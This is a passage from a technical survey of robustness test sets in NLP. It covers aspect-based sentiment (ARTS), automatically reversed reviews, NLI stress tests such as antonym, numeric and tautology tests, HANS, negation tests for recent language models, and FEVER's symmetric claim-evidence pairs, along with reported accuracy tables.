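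Overall scores have also changed little since 2023. *GHI* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, with a network that links each aspect to the relevant words. The extended model scored 76.13% on the laptop part of ARTS and 81.08% on the restaurant part, compared with 86.08% and 90.97% on the original test sets. The plain RoBERTa-large from 2023 scored slightly higher on ARTS, with 77.32% and 81.33%.

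These figures understate the gap between old and new items, because about a third of ARTS is unedited originals. If the same trained model produced both of Du and colleagues' scores, it correctly classified about 71% of the rewritten laptop items and 76% of the rewritten restaurant items. Du and colleagues don't break the result down by rule, so it isn't clear whether RevTgt is still the hardest.

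With instructions alone and no fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did about as well as BERT in Wu and colleagues' test (68.89% on laptops and 79.21% on restaurants). *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) found that adding a few examples to the prompt made GPT-3.5 more robust. Current language models are far ahead of GPT-3.5, so these scores are a poor guide to how they would do.

### Opinions that no single word expresses

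RevTgt needs explicit opinion words, so it leaves out 172 laptop items and 274 restaurant items. Many of these are probably neutral, with no opinion to reverse. But Xing and colleagues found that between 1.4% and 6.6% of items express sentiment in ways that depend on common sense. Their example is "a 2-hour wait", which a diner knows is a complaint even though "2-hour" has no antonym.

A rule that changed the number would have to account for what the number describes. Shortening a wait turns a complaint into praise, but shortening a laptop's battery life turns praise into a complaint. Du and colleagues give the example "The battery lasts only 2 hours", where a longer time would have made the customer happier.

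This omission matters because models do worse on such sentences. On a benchmark that contains only sentences without explicit opinion words, Du and colleagues' model had a macro-F1 score of 79.64% for restaurants and 81.96% for laptops, compared with 86.40% and 83.74% on the full test sets. (F1 combines the share of a label's items that the model identifies with how often the model is right when it gives that label, and macro-F1 averages this over the labels.) ARTS tests some of these sentences with AddDiff, which can append text to any sentence, but it never tests whether a model detects a reversal of their sentiment.

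Swapping antonyms can also fail when a review does contain opinion words. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026) give the example "The trackpad is nice and smooth". Swapping one adjective gives "poor and smooth", which both criticizes and praises the trackpad. Their proposed system, CAVE-ABSA, rewrites the whole opinion phrase, so a battery that "lasts all day" becomes one that "drains quickly". It then repairs the grammar and filters the results.

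The central filter uses a trained sentiment classifier *f*. For a rewritten sentence x′ with target aspect a*, the system requires

f(x′, a*) = the reversed label, and f(x′, aⱼ) = yⱼ for every other aspect aⱼ,

where yⱼ is the original label of that aspect. Other filters reject sentences that are too different from the original, ungrammatical or contradictory. To catch changes in meaning outside the edited phrase, the system also converts both sentences into graphs of who did what to whom and compares the parts that should have stayed the same.

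Checking labels with a classifier is convenient for making training data but risky for a test set. The system discards any correct rewrite that the classifier misjudges, so the sentences that are hardest for classifiers are the most likely to be removed. The remaining items could make a model similar to *f* look more robust than it is.

### The same rules for finding opinion words

In a related task, opinion extraction, a model must find the words that express an opinion about a given aspect. In "The food is tasty but the service is very bad!", the correct answer for the food is "tasty". Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Aspect-specific Context Modeling for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, found no robustness test for this task, so they applied the three ARTS rules to a version of the SemEval data with marked opinion words. The resulting set, ARTS-OE, has 1,002 laptop sentences with 2,404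 aspects to test and 2,009 restaurant sentences with 5,743. The original test data had 482 and 865 aspects, respectively.

The rules don't test quite the same thing here. If RevTgt replaces "tasty" with "nasty", the answer is a new word in the same place. A model that always picks the adjective closest to the aspect would be right both times, even if it couldn't tell praise from complaint. This item would therefore not reveal a version of MemNet's problem, failing to react to a changed opinion word. AddDiff challenges a model more directly, because every phrase it adds contains another opinion that the model could pick by mistake.

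### Reversing a whole review

When the task is to judge a whole review, a program can replace every opinion word and reverse the label, without working out which opinion belongs to which aspect. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, automated this, including the choice of words. They trained classifiers on the reversed reviews and tested them on reviews that people had reversed by hand.

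The main classifier was logistic regression, which gives each word a positive or negative coefficient and adds these up. In book reviews from Amazon's Kindle store, "free" had a coefficient of −1.41 because it often occurred in negative reviews such as "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". But "boring" makes this review negative, while "free" is a shortcut. A list of the words with the largest coefficients would contain both.

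To separate them, Wang and Culotta's program takes each word with a large coefficient and looks for two sentences that have opposite labels and are nearly identical apart from one such word in each. For example, "This was an amazing book" closely matches "This was a boring book". If the best match has a BERT similarity above 0.95, the program treats the word as one that decides the label. A word like "free" is less likely to pass, because swapping it for another word rarely reverses a review.

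The program then looks up antonyms of the selected words in online dictionaries and keeps only those whose coefficient has the opposite sign. It replaces every selected word in a review with an antonym and reverses the label. A negative review of a free book that sounded boring becomes a positive review of a free book that sounded interesting. Because "free" appears in both versions, training on both weakens its association with negative reviews, and its coefficient shrank to −0.92.

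This method selects few words, but most are good choices. Human annotators agreed with 27 of the 32 it chose for IMDb film reviews. The table gives the percentage accuracy of logistic regression on the original test reviews and on the versions that people had reversed. The reversed film reviews come from Kaushik and colleagues, and Wang and Culotta edited 500 Kindle sentences themselves.

| Training data | IMDb, original | IMDb, reversed | Kindle, original | Kindle, reversed |
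|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 81.6 | 61.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| Plus automatic reversals, words chosen by the program | 74.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 62.4 |
| Plus automatic reversals, words chosen by annotators | 77.3 | 85.7 | 75.2 | 72.0 |
| Plus reversals written by people | 81.8 | 86.9 | Not available | Not available |

When trained only on original reviews, the classifier did barely better than chance on the reversed Kindle sentences. Adding automatic reversals to the training data helped on both datasets. When annotators chose the words from the whole vocabulary, picking 282 for IMDb and 264 for Kindle, the classifier scored within about a point of one trained on human-rewritten reviews when tested on reversed film reviews.

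Training on the automatic data also lowered accuracy on the original reviews. Wang and Culotta explain this as the loss of shortcuts that still work on the original test data. That may be part of the reason, but reversals written by people also weaken the shortcuts, and training on them did not lower accuracy on the original film reviews. Wrong labels in the automatic data seem a likelier cause. According to *CORE* (2022), IMDb reviews average 233 words. If a negative review expresses ten opinions and the program's list covers only two, the edited review is still mostly negative, but the program labels it positive.

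Later systems have moved away from single-word swaps. CORE, which also makes training data, picks out the sentences in a long review that express sentiment, since much of the rest only describes the plot or the cast. For each one, it searches a collection of about 8 million sentences for ones with the opposite sentiment and uses them to guide the edit. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) keeps words for the topic, such as "movie" and "plot devices", and uses a language model to write new text around them with the opposite sentiment. The paper reports that this reverses the sentiment more reliably than minimal edits like Wang and Culotta's, which sometimes leave it unchanged and can damage the grammar.

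General-purpose language models can now carry out the whole reversal from a short instruction. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model classifies a film review and then makes the smallest edit that would reverse its answer. One example describes a film as dull and predictable and adds that it "failed to engage the audience". The model's version describes it as "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". But the edit is meant to explain the model's own classification, so the model is instructed to produce a text that it would itself label positive. If it has misread the original review, a human reader may label the edited text differently.

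## Swapping antonyms, changing numbers and adding tautologies in inference pairs

Reversing every opinion in a review reverses its label, because the label describes a single text. In natural language inference, the label describes how two sentences relate, so it is harder to predict how editing one of them will affect the label. Rule writers mostly avoid this problem either by building the hypothesis from the premise, so that the two differ only in a word or number whose effect is known, or by adding text that can't affect the relation between any two sentences. Naik and colleagues used both methods in their stress tests for MultiNLI models.

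### Starting from a model's mistakes

Naik and colleagues chose what to test by analyzing 100 mistakes made by a leading model. The model was a *sentence encoder*, a network that separately turns each sentence in a pair into a list of numbers and then compares the two lists.

The largest group of errors (29%) involved word overlap. The model tended to predict entailment when the sentences shared many words and neutral when they shared few. In one example, the premise is a question about whether something could cause a decline in postal volumes, and the hypothesis is that there may not be a decline. The sentences share most of their words, and the model wrongly predicted entailment.

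Negation words such as "not" accounted for the 13% mentioned earlier. In another 5%, the model missed a contradiction that depended on antonyms such as "show" and "hide", and 4% required reasoning about numbers. Naik and colleagues built tests for these four groups and for two smaller ones, long premises and spelling errors. They built none for errors that required world knowledge (12%), items that people also found unclear (6%) or errors with no obvious cause (26%).

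Antonyms and numbers together account for less than a tenth of the errors. A model could therefore fail both tests badly and lose only a few points on MultiNLI itself.

### Antonyms

The antonym test builds each pair from a single sentence. A program searches every premise and hypothesis in the MultiNLI development set for adjectives and nouns. It identifies the sense of each word using the Lesk algorithm, which compares dictionary definitions with the surrounding words, and then replaces the word with an antonym from WordNet. The original sentence becomes the premise, the edited one becomes the hypothesis, and the pair is labeled a contradiction. For example, "I love the Cinderella story" is paired with "I hate the Cinderella story". The rule produced 1,561 pairs from the matched genres and 1,734 from the mismatched ones.

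Choosing the right sense of a word helps avoid errors like the laptop that became "dark" instead of "heavy", but even a correct antonym may not produce a contradiction, as in the weather example. Naik and colleagues mention another case, a transcribed remark that ends in "yes". Changing that word to "no" leaves the rest of the statement as it was.

Six sentence encoders, all from before BERT, scored between 3.6% and 36.4% on the antonym pairs, where random guessing would give 33%. The system with the best MultiNLI score (74.2% on the matched set) got only 15.1% of the matched antonym pairs right. On average, 86% of the errors on these pairs were false predictions of entailment. The two sentences in each pair differ by only one word, so a model that relies on word overlap would be expected to make this error. CBOW, a simple baseline that adds up the numbers representing each word, had the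 lowest scores. Changing one word in a long sentence makes little difference to such a sum.

Seeing an antonym pair in training seems to have helped the systems, but it was often not enough for them to get the pair right. Naik and colleagues compared the best and worst of the four published systems on this test. Of the antonym pairs that both got right, 89.8% had occurred in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57.2% of those that both got wrong.

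MultiNLI also has a small set of ordinary pairs that its creators marked as involving antonyms. The two simplest systems averaged 67% on these but scored at most 13.2% on the generated pairs. Naik and colleagues suggest that the ordinary pairs contain other cues to the answer. The generated pairs lack most of those cues but also have far more word overlap than usual, so the low scores don't show that the systems had learned nothing about antonyms.

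### Numbers

Few MultiNLI sentences contain quantities, so Naik and colleagues took premises from AQuA-RAT, a collection of algebra problems. They discarded problems with long solutions, split the rest into sentences, and kept sentences that contained both a number and the name of a person, place or organization. This left about 2,500 premises. The program makes a pair with each label from a premise such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement":

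- For entailment, it changes the number and adds "less than" if the new number is higher or "more than" if it is lower. For example, Tim has less than 750 pounds.
- For contradiction, it either changes the number without adding anything (Tim has 400 pounds) or keeps the number and adds one of the two phrases (Tim has more than 350 pounds).
- For neutral, it swaps the two sentences of the entailed pair. If Tim has less than 750 pounds, he may or may not have 350.

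The contradictions depend on reading "350 pounds" as exactly 350, which is the normal reading in an algebra problem. Annotators judged 98% of a sample to be trivial for people.

The 7,596 pairs are split about equally among the labels, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 33%. All six systems scored lower, between 21.2% and 31.3%. Naik and colleagues found that 78% of the errors shared by the best and worst systems were false predictions of entailment. Most of the other shared errors were entailed pairs with "more than" or "less than" that the systems mislabeled as contradictions. Crowd workers often used these phrases to write false sentences for MultiNLI, so the systems may have learned them as cues for contradiction.

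### Why adding a tautology preserves the label

A *tautology* is a statement that is true in every possible situation, such as "true is true". Let p be the premise, h the hypothesis and T a tautology. The combined statement h ∧ T ("h and T") is true in exactly the same situations as h, because T never fails. Adding T to the hypothesis therefore preserves each of the three labels:

- Entailment means p ⇒ h, so h is true whenever p is. T is always true, so h ∧ T is also true whenever p is. This gives p ⇒ (h ∧ T).
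- Contradiction means p ⇒ ¬h, so h is false whenever p is true. If h is false, h ∧ T is false as well. This gives p ⇒ ¬(h ∧ T).
- Neutral means that neither p ⇒ h nor p ⇒ ¬h holds. If p entailed h ∧ T, it would also entail h. If p ruled out h ∧ T, it would also rule out h, because T can't be the part that fails. Neither is the case, so the pair stays neutral.

The same reasoning applies to the premise. Since p ∧ T is true in exactly the same situations as p, it entails and rules out the same hypotheses. Repeating the step shows that adding several tautologies doesn't change the label either.

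The proof assumes that "and" joins the tautology to the whole sentence, but in English it sometimes joins only to a clause inside it. If the hypothesis is "Boris thinks the train is late", adding "and true is true" could mean that Boris also thinks true is true. A premise about his views on the train does not strictly entail that, although most readers would probably ignore the problem.

Naik and colleagues made three tests this way, each from the whole MultiNLI development set. The "word overlap" test adds "and true is true" to every hypothesis, and the "negation" test adds "and false is not true". The "length mismatch" test adds "and true is true" five times to every premise. A model that ignored the additions would score the same as before. The table shows percent accuracy on the matched genres.

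| System | Original | Hypothesis + "and true is true" | Hypothesis + "and false is not true" | Premise + "and true is true" five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked encoder (best on MultiNLI) | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 |
| Gated-attention encoder | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 |
| BiLSTM baseline | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
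| CBOW baseline | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 |
| Average | 70.5 | 53.3 | 47.2 | 52.8 |

### Whether such odd sentences are a fair test

People don't normally end a sentence with "and true is true". Readers usually assume that a writer has a reason for including something, so they might look for a hidden meaning in the extra words. If people also changed their answers, the same change by a model would be hard to count as an error.

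To check this, Naik and colleagues asked three annotators to label samples of the edited pairs. Their labels agreed with the official ones 91% of the time for the word overlap test and 85% for the length mismatch test, similar to the agreement on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. People evidently have little trouble ignoring "true is true". Naik and colleagues give no agreement figure for "false is not true", the addition that caused the largest average drop. This phrase is slightly harder to process, but that seems unlikely to explain a drop of 23 points.

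So the tests are fair in the sense that the edited pairs still have a clear answer, but it is harder to tell what a model's failure means. On the negation test, the systems made more false predictions of *neutral*, but not of contradiction. The test was meant to show that the word "not" pushes models toward contradiction, as it did in the error analysis.

The "true is true" results support the same conclusion, because that phrase contains no negation. Adding it lowered average accuracy by 17 points, about three quarters of the drop caused by "false is not true". The stacked encoder lost 27 points with "true is true" and 35 with "false is not true". The 8-point difference could be due to "not", the word "false" or the extra length.

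The systems more likely treated any new material in the hypothesis as a sign of neutral, a shortcut that doesn't depend on negation and that they could have learned from the purpose clauses in the training data. False predictions of neutral made up 33% of the gated-attention encoder's errors on the original data, but 85% when every hypothesis ended in "and true is true".

The word overlap test also has a misleading name. Adding words that don't occur in the premise reduces the overlap, so this test can't show whether high overlap makes a model predict entailment.

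A model can also learn to ignore only one particular phrase. When Naik and colleagues trained the BiLSTM baseline on examples with "false is not true", its accuracy recovered on examples with that phrase but was only 49% on examples with "green is not red".

### When every correct answer is the same

Every pair in the antonym test is labeled contradiction, so a model that always predicts "contradiction" would score 100%. Because some of the labels are wrong, it would score higher than a model that classified every pair correctly.

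Few developers would build such a model, but a more realistic one might predict contradiction whenever two sentences differ in only one word. It would also get every antonym pair right, but it would wrongly predict that "The girl is joyful" contradicts "The girl is happy". The test has no synonym pairs that could reveal this error.

The low scores in 2018 are therefore more informative than high scores would have been. They show that the systems failed to predict contradiction when they should have, whereas high scores could come from knowing antonyms or from a general tendency to predict contradiction.

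TextFlint's SwapAnt transformation also creates pairs from antonyms, but Gui and colleagues compare accuracy on the same items before and after the edit, which shows whether the items were already hard. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models, including several versions of BERT and its successors, on MultiNLI. The edit reduced average accuracy from 88.58% to 65.25%. ALBERT-base, a compact relative of BERT, fell the furthest, from 87.45% to 50.20%, while XLNet-large had the highest accuracy after the edit, at 75.69%.

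Gui and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with contradictions expressed through antonyms. If all the edited pairs are contradictions, as this conclusion suggests, SwapAnt has the same weakness as the earlier test. SwapAnt also seems small. The reported scores are all multiples of 1/255, which implies about 255 items, so each answer is worth 0.4 points.

The same eight models did worse on NumWord, TextFlint's test of numerical reasoning, where their average accuracy fell from 86.00% to 50.60%. ALBERT-xxlarge had the highest score on the original items but the lowest on the edited ones (46.84%).

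### Replacing one familiar word

A model may fail an antonym test because it has never seen the antonym or because the rest of the sentence is confusing. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) tried to rule out both explanations. They took premises from the SNLI training data, which the models had already seen, and made each hypothesis by replacing a single word or short phrase. Every new word also occurred somewhere in the training data.

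Replacing a word with a synonym or a more general term produces an entailed pair. Replacing it with an antonym or a different member of the same category, such as "electric guitar" for "saxophone", produces a contradiction. The second kind of contradiction depends on an SNLI convention that both sentences describe the same event. If a caption mentions only a saxophone, annotators assume the person isn't holding a guitar, even though someone can own both.

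Glockner and colleagues took most of the replacement words from websites for English learners. They removed sentences in which the new word formed an unusual combination with its neighbor, such as "Michael Syria" from "Michael Jordan". Three crowd workers then answered simple questions about every remaining pair, and the majority answer determined the label. The labels are therefore more reliable than those of the stress tests, where people checked only samples.

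As expected, people find the new test easier than SNLI. Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on the SNLI test set. But three neural models trained on SNLI scored only 51.9% to 65.6% on the new test, compared with 84.7% to 87.9% on SNLI itself.

A simple rule did much better, scoring 85.8%. It looks up how the old and new words are related in WordNet and ignores the rest of the sentence. The next table compares its scores, in percent, with those of ESIM, the best of the three neural models, on some of the categories.

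| Category | Example | Pairs | ESIM | WordNet rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | red / blue | 699 | 96.1 | 98.7 |
| Counting numbers | five / seven | 759 | 75.5 | 98.6 |
| Antonyms from word lists | loves / dislikes | 1,147 | 70.4 | 95.5 |
| Countries | Mexico / Peru | 613 | 25.4 | 100.0 |
| Positions in an order | fifth / 16th | 663 | 21.0 | 40.7 |
| Planets | Mars / Venus | 60 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
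| Synonyms | happy / joyful | 894 | 99.7 | 70.5 |

ESIM's near-perfect score on synonyms probably does not mean that it recognized them, because a model that predicts entailment for any two similar sentences would also score well. ESIM's low scores on countries and planets suggest that it often made predictions this way.

ESIM's success on contradictions depended heavily on how often a pair of words had occurred on opposite sides of a contradiction in the training data. It scored 40.2% on pairs that had never occurred this way, 70.6% on pairs that had done so one to four times, and 98.5% on pairs that had done so at least 100 times. SNLI's photo captions often mention colors but rarely planets. The model could learn that two words exclude each other, but it had to learn this separately for each pair.

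Missing knowledge about words seems to be the main problem. KIM, a version of ESIM that also receives word relations from WordNet, scored 83.5%. Without these relations, even a model that had seen all the words could not identify which were incompatible.

The labels are again very uneven. Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, so always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4%, higher than any system Glockner and colleagues tested. Because of this imbalance, they warn against using the set for training or as the main test of a model. The scores by category are more useful than the total, especially if one reads the synonym score alongside the others.

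### Sentences that share every word

The tests so far don't cover the most common type of error in Naik and colleagues' analysis, in which a model wrongly predicts entailment because the premise and hypothesis share many words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduces a challenge set for this shortcut, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). Every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, sometimes in a slightly different form. A model has to work out who did what to whom, because it can't solve these pairs by knowing antonyms or noticing a new word.

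HANS tests three versions of the shortcut. The broadest is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. A narrower version requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the narrowest requires it to be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. Each version often gives the right answer. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge".

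McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of the three versions of the shortcut, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled in each template to make 1,000 pairs, or 30,000 in total. Half of the pairs are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% overall but 0% on the pairs that are not entailments.

McCoy and colleagues used templates instead of existing examples, which let them control the vocabulary. A pair such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student" would be too easy, because the hypothesis is absurd on its own. HANS therefore mostly describes people, such as doctors, actors and judges, who could plausibly do the described actions to each other. Its verbs also occur at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data in each grammatical pattern the test uses.

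The HANS templates don't distinguish neutral from contradiction, because the difference was often unclear. "The actor was helped by the judge" does not rule out that the actor also helped the judge, but many readers would assume it does. Either answer counts as "non-entailment".

BERT scored about 84% on MultiNLI. The table gives its accuracy on HANS in percent, averaged over the five templates of each kind.

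| Version of the shortcut | Example where it fails | Shortcut is right | Shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words occur in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95 | 16 |
| Unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99 | 4 |
| Complete grammatical unit | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 100 | 16 |

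BERT's overall accuracy is about 55%, close to chance, because it almost always answered "entailment". A model that guessed would be right about half the time in both columns. On pairs that only swap the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT scored 0%. Three older models did even worse on most of the templates where the shortcut fails.

Some of the sentences are hard for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy, while three linguists reached 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so difficulty alone can't explain why the models' errors were so one-sided.

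MultiNLI does little to discourage the overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples that support its broadest version and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could classify these correctly by learning that negation signals contradiction, and still use the shortcut for everything else.

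A model can be misled by an answer that shares many words with the input, even if its fine-tuning data does not reward choosing such answers. Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*, studied SWAG, a dataset in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene. A classifier that used only word overlap scored 26%, about the same as guessing. They then replaced one of the wrong continuations with a copy of the original sentence with the first verb changed to its antonym. They made similar sets by swapping the subject and object or changing a name. On these sets, models fine-tuned on SWAG scored below chance because they often chose the altered copy.

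This multiple-choice format stops a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer. But the near-copy is always wrong, so a model that avoided any continuation resembling the original sentence would pass. Some near-copies are also plausible. In one, people who were sitting on terraces are now standing on them, which could easily happen next.

### Negation in newer models

Adding a tautology turned out to be a poor way to test negation, because the added "not" has no effect on the answer. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, instead negate the sentences themselves. Their test pairs simple sentences such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA". Let p₁ and p₂ be +1 if the first or second sentence is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. Let m be 1 if both describe the same event and 0 if they don't. The label depends on

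r = m · p₁ · p₂.

The second sentence must be true if r is +1 and false if r is −1, and is undetermined if r is 0. In the example, r = 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, so the second sentence is false. If John visited PlaceB instead, m would be 0 and the negation would not matter. When the events match, "did not" occurs equally often with true and false answers, so a model can't succeed by treating it as a sign of contradiction.

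Doan and colleagues gave this test to seven open-weight models, which received only instructions and had to answer with a single letter. Three scored above 85% on every part, while the other four scored below 60% when the events differed. Qwen3-8B, one of the best three, was almost perfect when the events matched, and scored 98.9% when the prompt contained two irrelevant events, some of them negated.

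Sentences from MultiNLI were harder. Doan and colleagues collected 155 groups of four pairs, covering every combination of affirmative and negated sentences. The table gives accuracy on single pairs and *group accuracy*, the share of groups in which the model got all four pairs right.

| Model | Single pairs | Complete groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2% | 54.8% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 54.8% | 18.1% |
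| Always answering "true" | 50% | 0% |

Two pairs in each group are true and two are false, so Phi-4 Mini did little better on single pairs than a model that always gives the same answer. Its group accuracy shows that it sometimes followed the negation, but not reliably.

The formula alone can't determine the labels of the MultiNLI groups. "The dog is running in the park" entails "The dog is running", but if the dog is *not* running in the park, it may be running somewhere else, so negating both sentences turns this entailment into a neutral pair. Doan and colleagues therefore kept only groups whose labels fit the pattern true, false, false, true, which makes the set small and selective.

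They also looked inside the models for signs that the negation affected the answer. In Qwen3-8B, they found a part of the internal state that tracks whether the two sentences agree. Replacing its value with one from an example with the opposite relation reversed the model's preference between "true" and "false" in 91.4% of the MultiNLI cases. This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the model compares the sentences rather than just reacting to the word "not".

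Stronger models do well on some formal tests of negation. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) presents logic problems in plain English, specifies how to interpret "not" and uses logic software to compute the answers. Two frontier models got every problem in the main set right, while the best open model scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the interpretation. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models with overall accuracy above 90% mostly handled negation well. The exceptions included GPT-4o, which scored at or below chance on three types of inference with negation when the prompt contained no examples.

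Models can still fail on negation in other tasks. *FLUKE* (2025) reports that negation caused major problems for every model it tested when the task was to find contradictions in dialogues. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added negations to questions that models had answered correctly, producing questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be correct, but the models often still answered Madrid. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%.

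Questions like this are almost as unusual as "and true is true", and a model might treat the "not" as a typing error. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but people rarely ask for something that is *not* a capital. The open models they tested were more likely to repeat an answer when their confidence in it had been higher. Yoon and colleagues argue that the models failed to suppress a strong association, but the models could also have been answering the question the user seemed to have meant.

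## Symmetric claim and evidence pairs for fact verification

Negation is a strong cue in FEVER too. In the best-known test for it, Schuster and colleagues kept the claim and changed the evidence, rather than adding "not" to the claim. Their example is the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was correct until she won in July 2019. A system should change its answer after reading her updated Wikipedia page, but it can't if it judges the claim by its wording, because the wording is still the same.

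### Phrases that predict "refuted"

The conditional probability p(l | w), which earlier picked out "Nobody" in SNLI, favors rare words. A phrase that occurs twice, both times in refuted claims, gets a perfect score. Schuster and colleagues therefore ranked two-word phrases by *local mutual information* (LMI), which also depends on how common the phrase is. For a phrase *w* and a label *l*,

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) ).

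Here p(w, l) is the fraction of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are occurrences of *w* in claims labeled *l*, and p(l) is the fraction that are in claims labeled *l*. The logarithm is positive if *w* occurs with label *l* at a higher rate than phrases do on average. Multiplying by p(w, l) keeps the scores of rare phrases small.

The table shows some of the ten phrases with the highest LMI for the refuted label in the training data. About 20% of the training claims and a third of the development claims have this label.

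| Phrase | LMI × 10⁶, training | p(refuted given phrase), training | p(refuted given phrase), development |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| yet to | 721 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| does not | 680 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| refused to | 638 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| failed to | 613 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| to be | 438 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| unable to | 369 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

"To be" is on the list mainly because it is so common. Most of the others are negations, and six of the top ten negate or restrict a claim without using "not". FEVER's creators had tried to discourage the use of "not", so the annotators may have found other ways to negate.

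The cues for the other two labels are weaker. "United States" has the highest LMI for supported claims, but only 64% of its occurrences in the training data are in such claims, and 55% of claims overall are supported. Schuster and colleagues estimate that the top 1,000 phrases for each label could reveal the label of 34.3% of the refuted claims in the development data, 32.8% of the supported ones and 16.2% of those with insufficient evidence.

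### Two claims, two pieces of evidence, four pairs

To make these cues useless, Schuster and colleagues took 239 claim-evidence pairs from FEVER, 99 supported and 140 refuted. For each pair, people wrote a new claim and new evidence by hand, following a fixed scheme. The new pair must have the same relation as the original pair but state a contrary fact. For example, if the original evidence refutes the original claim, the new evidence must refute the new claim and support the original claim, and the original evidence must support the new claim.

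One of their examples concerns the basketball player Magic Johnson:

| | Original evidence: "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." | New evidence: "He played for the Giants and no other team." |
|---|---|---|
| **Original claim:** "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers." | Refuted (original pair) | Supported (crossed pair) |
| **New claim:** "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers." | Supported (crossed pair) | Refuted (hand-written pair) |

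The two crossed pairs require no new text, so the 239 original pairs become 239 quadruples, or 956 pairs. "Did not" now occurs once with each label. The new evidence is also factually false, so a model has to rely on the given text rather than on what it learned about basketball during pretraining.

This scheme is demanding because each new sentence has to fit two others, and Schuster and colleagues' main example does not quite meet that requirement. The original evidence is that Stanley Williams belonged to a street gang with roots in South Central Los Angeles, and the new claim is that he moved from Cuba to California when he was 15. The scheme labels this crossed pair "supported", but the evidence, at least as quoted, mentions neither the move nor his age, so it would be insufficient under FEVER's strict guidelines. Such cases are probably uncommon, since two annotators agreed with the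 official labels on 94% of a sample.

### What a model can score without the evidence

Call the original claim and evidence *c* and *e*, and the new ones *c′* and *e′*. If the original label is *y* and the opposite label is *ȳ*, the quadruple is

(c, e) → y, (c′, e′) → y, (c, e′) → ȳ, (c′, e) → ȳ.

A claim-only model gives the same answer for both pairs that contain the claim *c*. These pairs have opposite labels, so an answer of "supported" or "refuted" is right for exactly one of them. The same is true of *c′*, so a model that gives only these two answers gets two of the four pairs right, whatever it has learned about the claims, and scores exactly 50% on any collection of complete quadruples. A model that sometimes answers "insufficient" scores less, because that answer is wrong for both pairs. The same argument with claims and evidence exchanged shows that an evidence-only model also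 scores 50%.

The result is different if the test leaves out the original pair. Suppose a claim-only model is right on (c, e). It is then wrong on (c, e′), and it still gets one of the two pairs containing *c′* right, so it scores one out of three. If it is wrong on the original pair, it scores two out of three. A claim-only model with accuracy *a* on the original pairs therefore has an accuracy on the new pairs of

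(1 · a + 2 · (1 − a)) / 3 = (2 − a) / 3.

A model that relies on the shortcut scores 50% on the new pairs if it guesses on the original pairs, but only 33.3% if it gets all the originals right. Its score on the new pairs falls as the shortcut works better on the original data.

### Which pairs the published scores cover

Schuster and colleagues tested three models fine-tuned on FEVER: NSMN, ESIM and BERT. NSMN, which is related to ESIM, was the leading system in the first FEVER competition. The table shows the models' accuracy, in percent, on supported and refuted pairs when given the evidence.

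| Model | FEVER development data | Symmetric test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 | 23.1 |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 | 24.9 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 | 27.9 |

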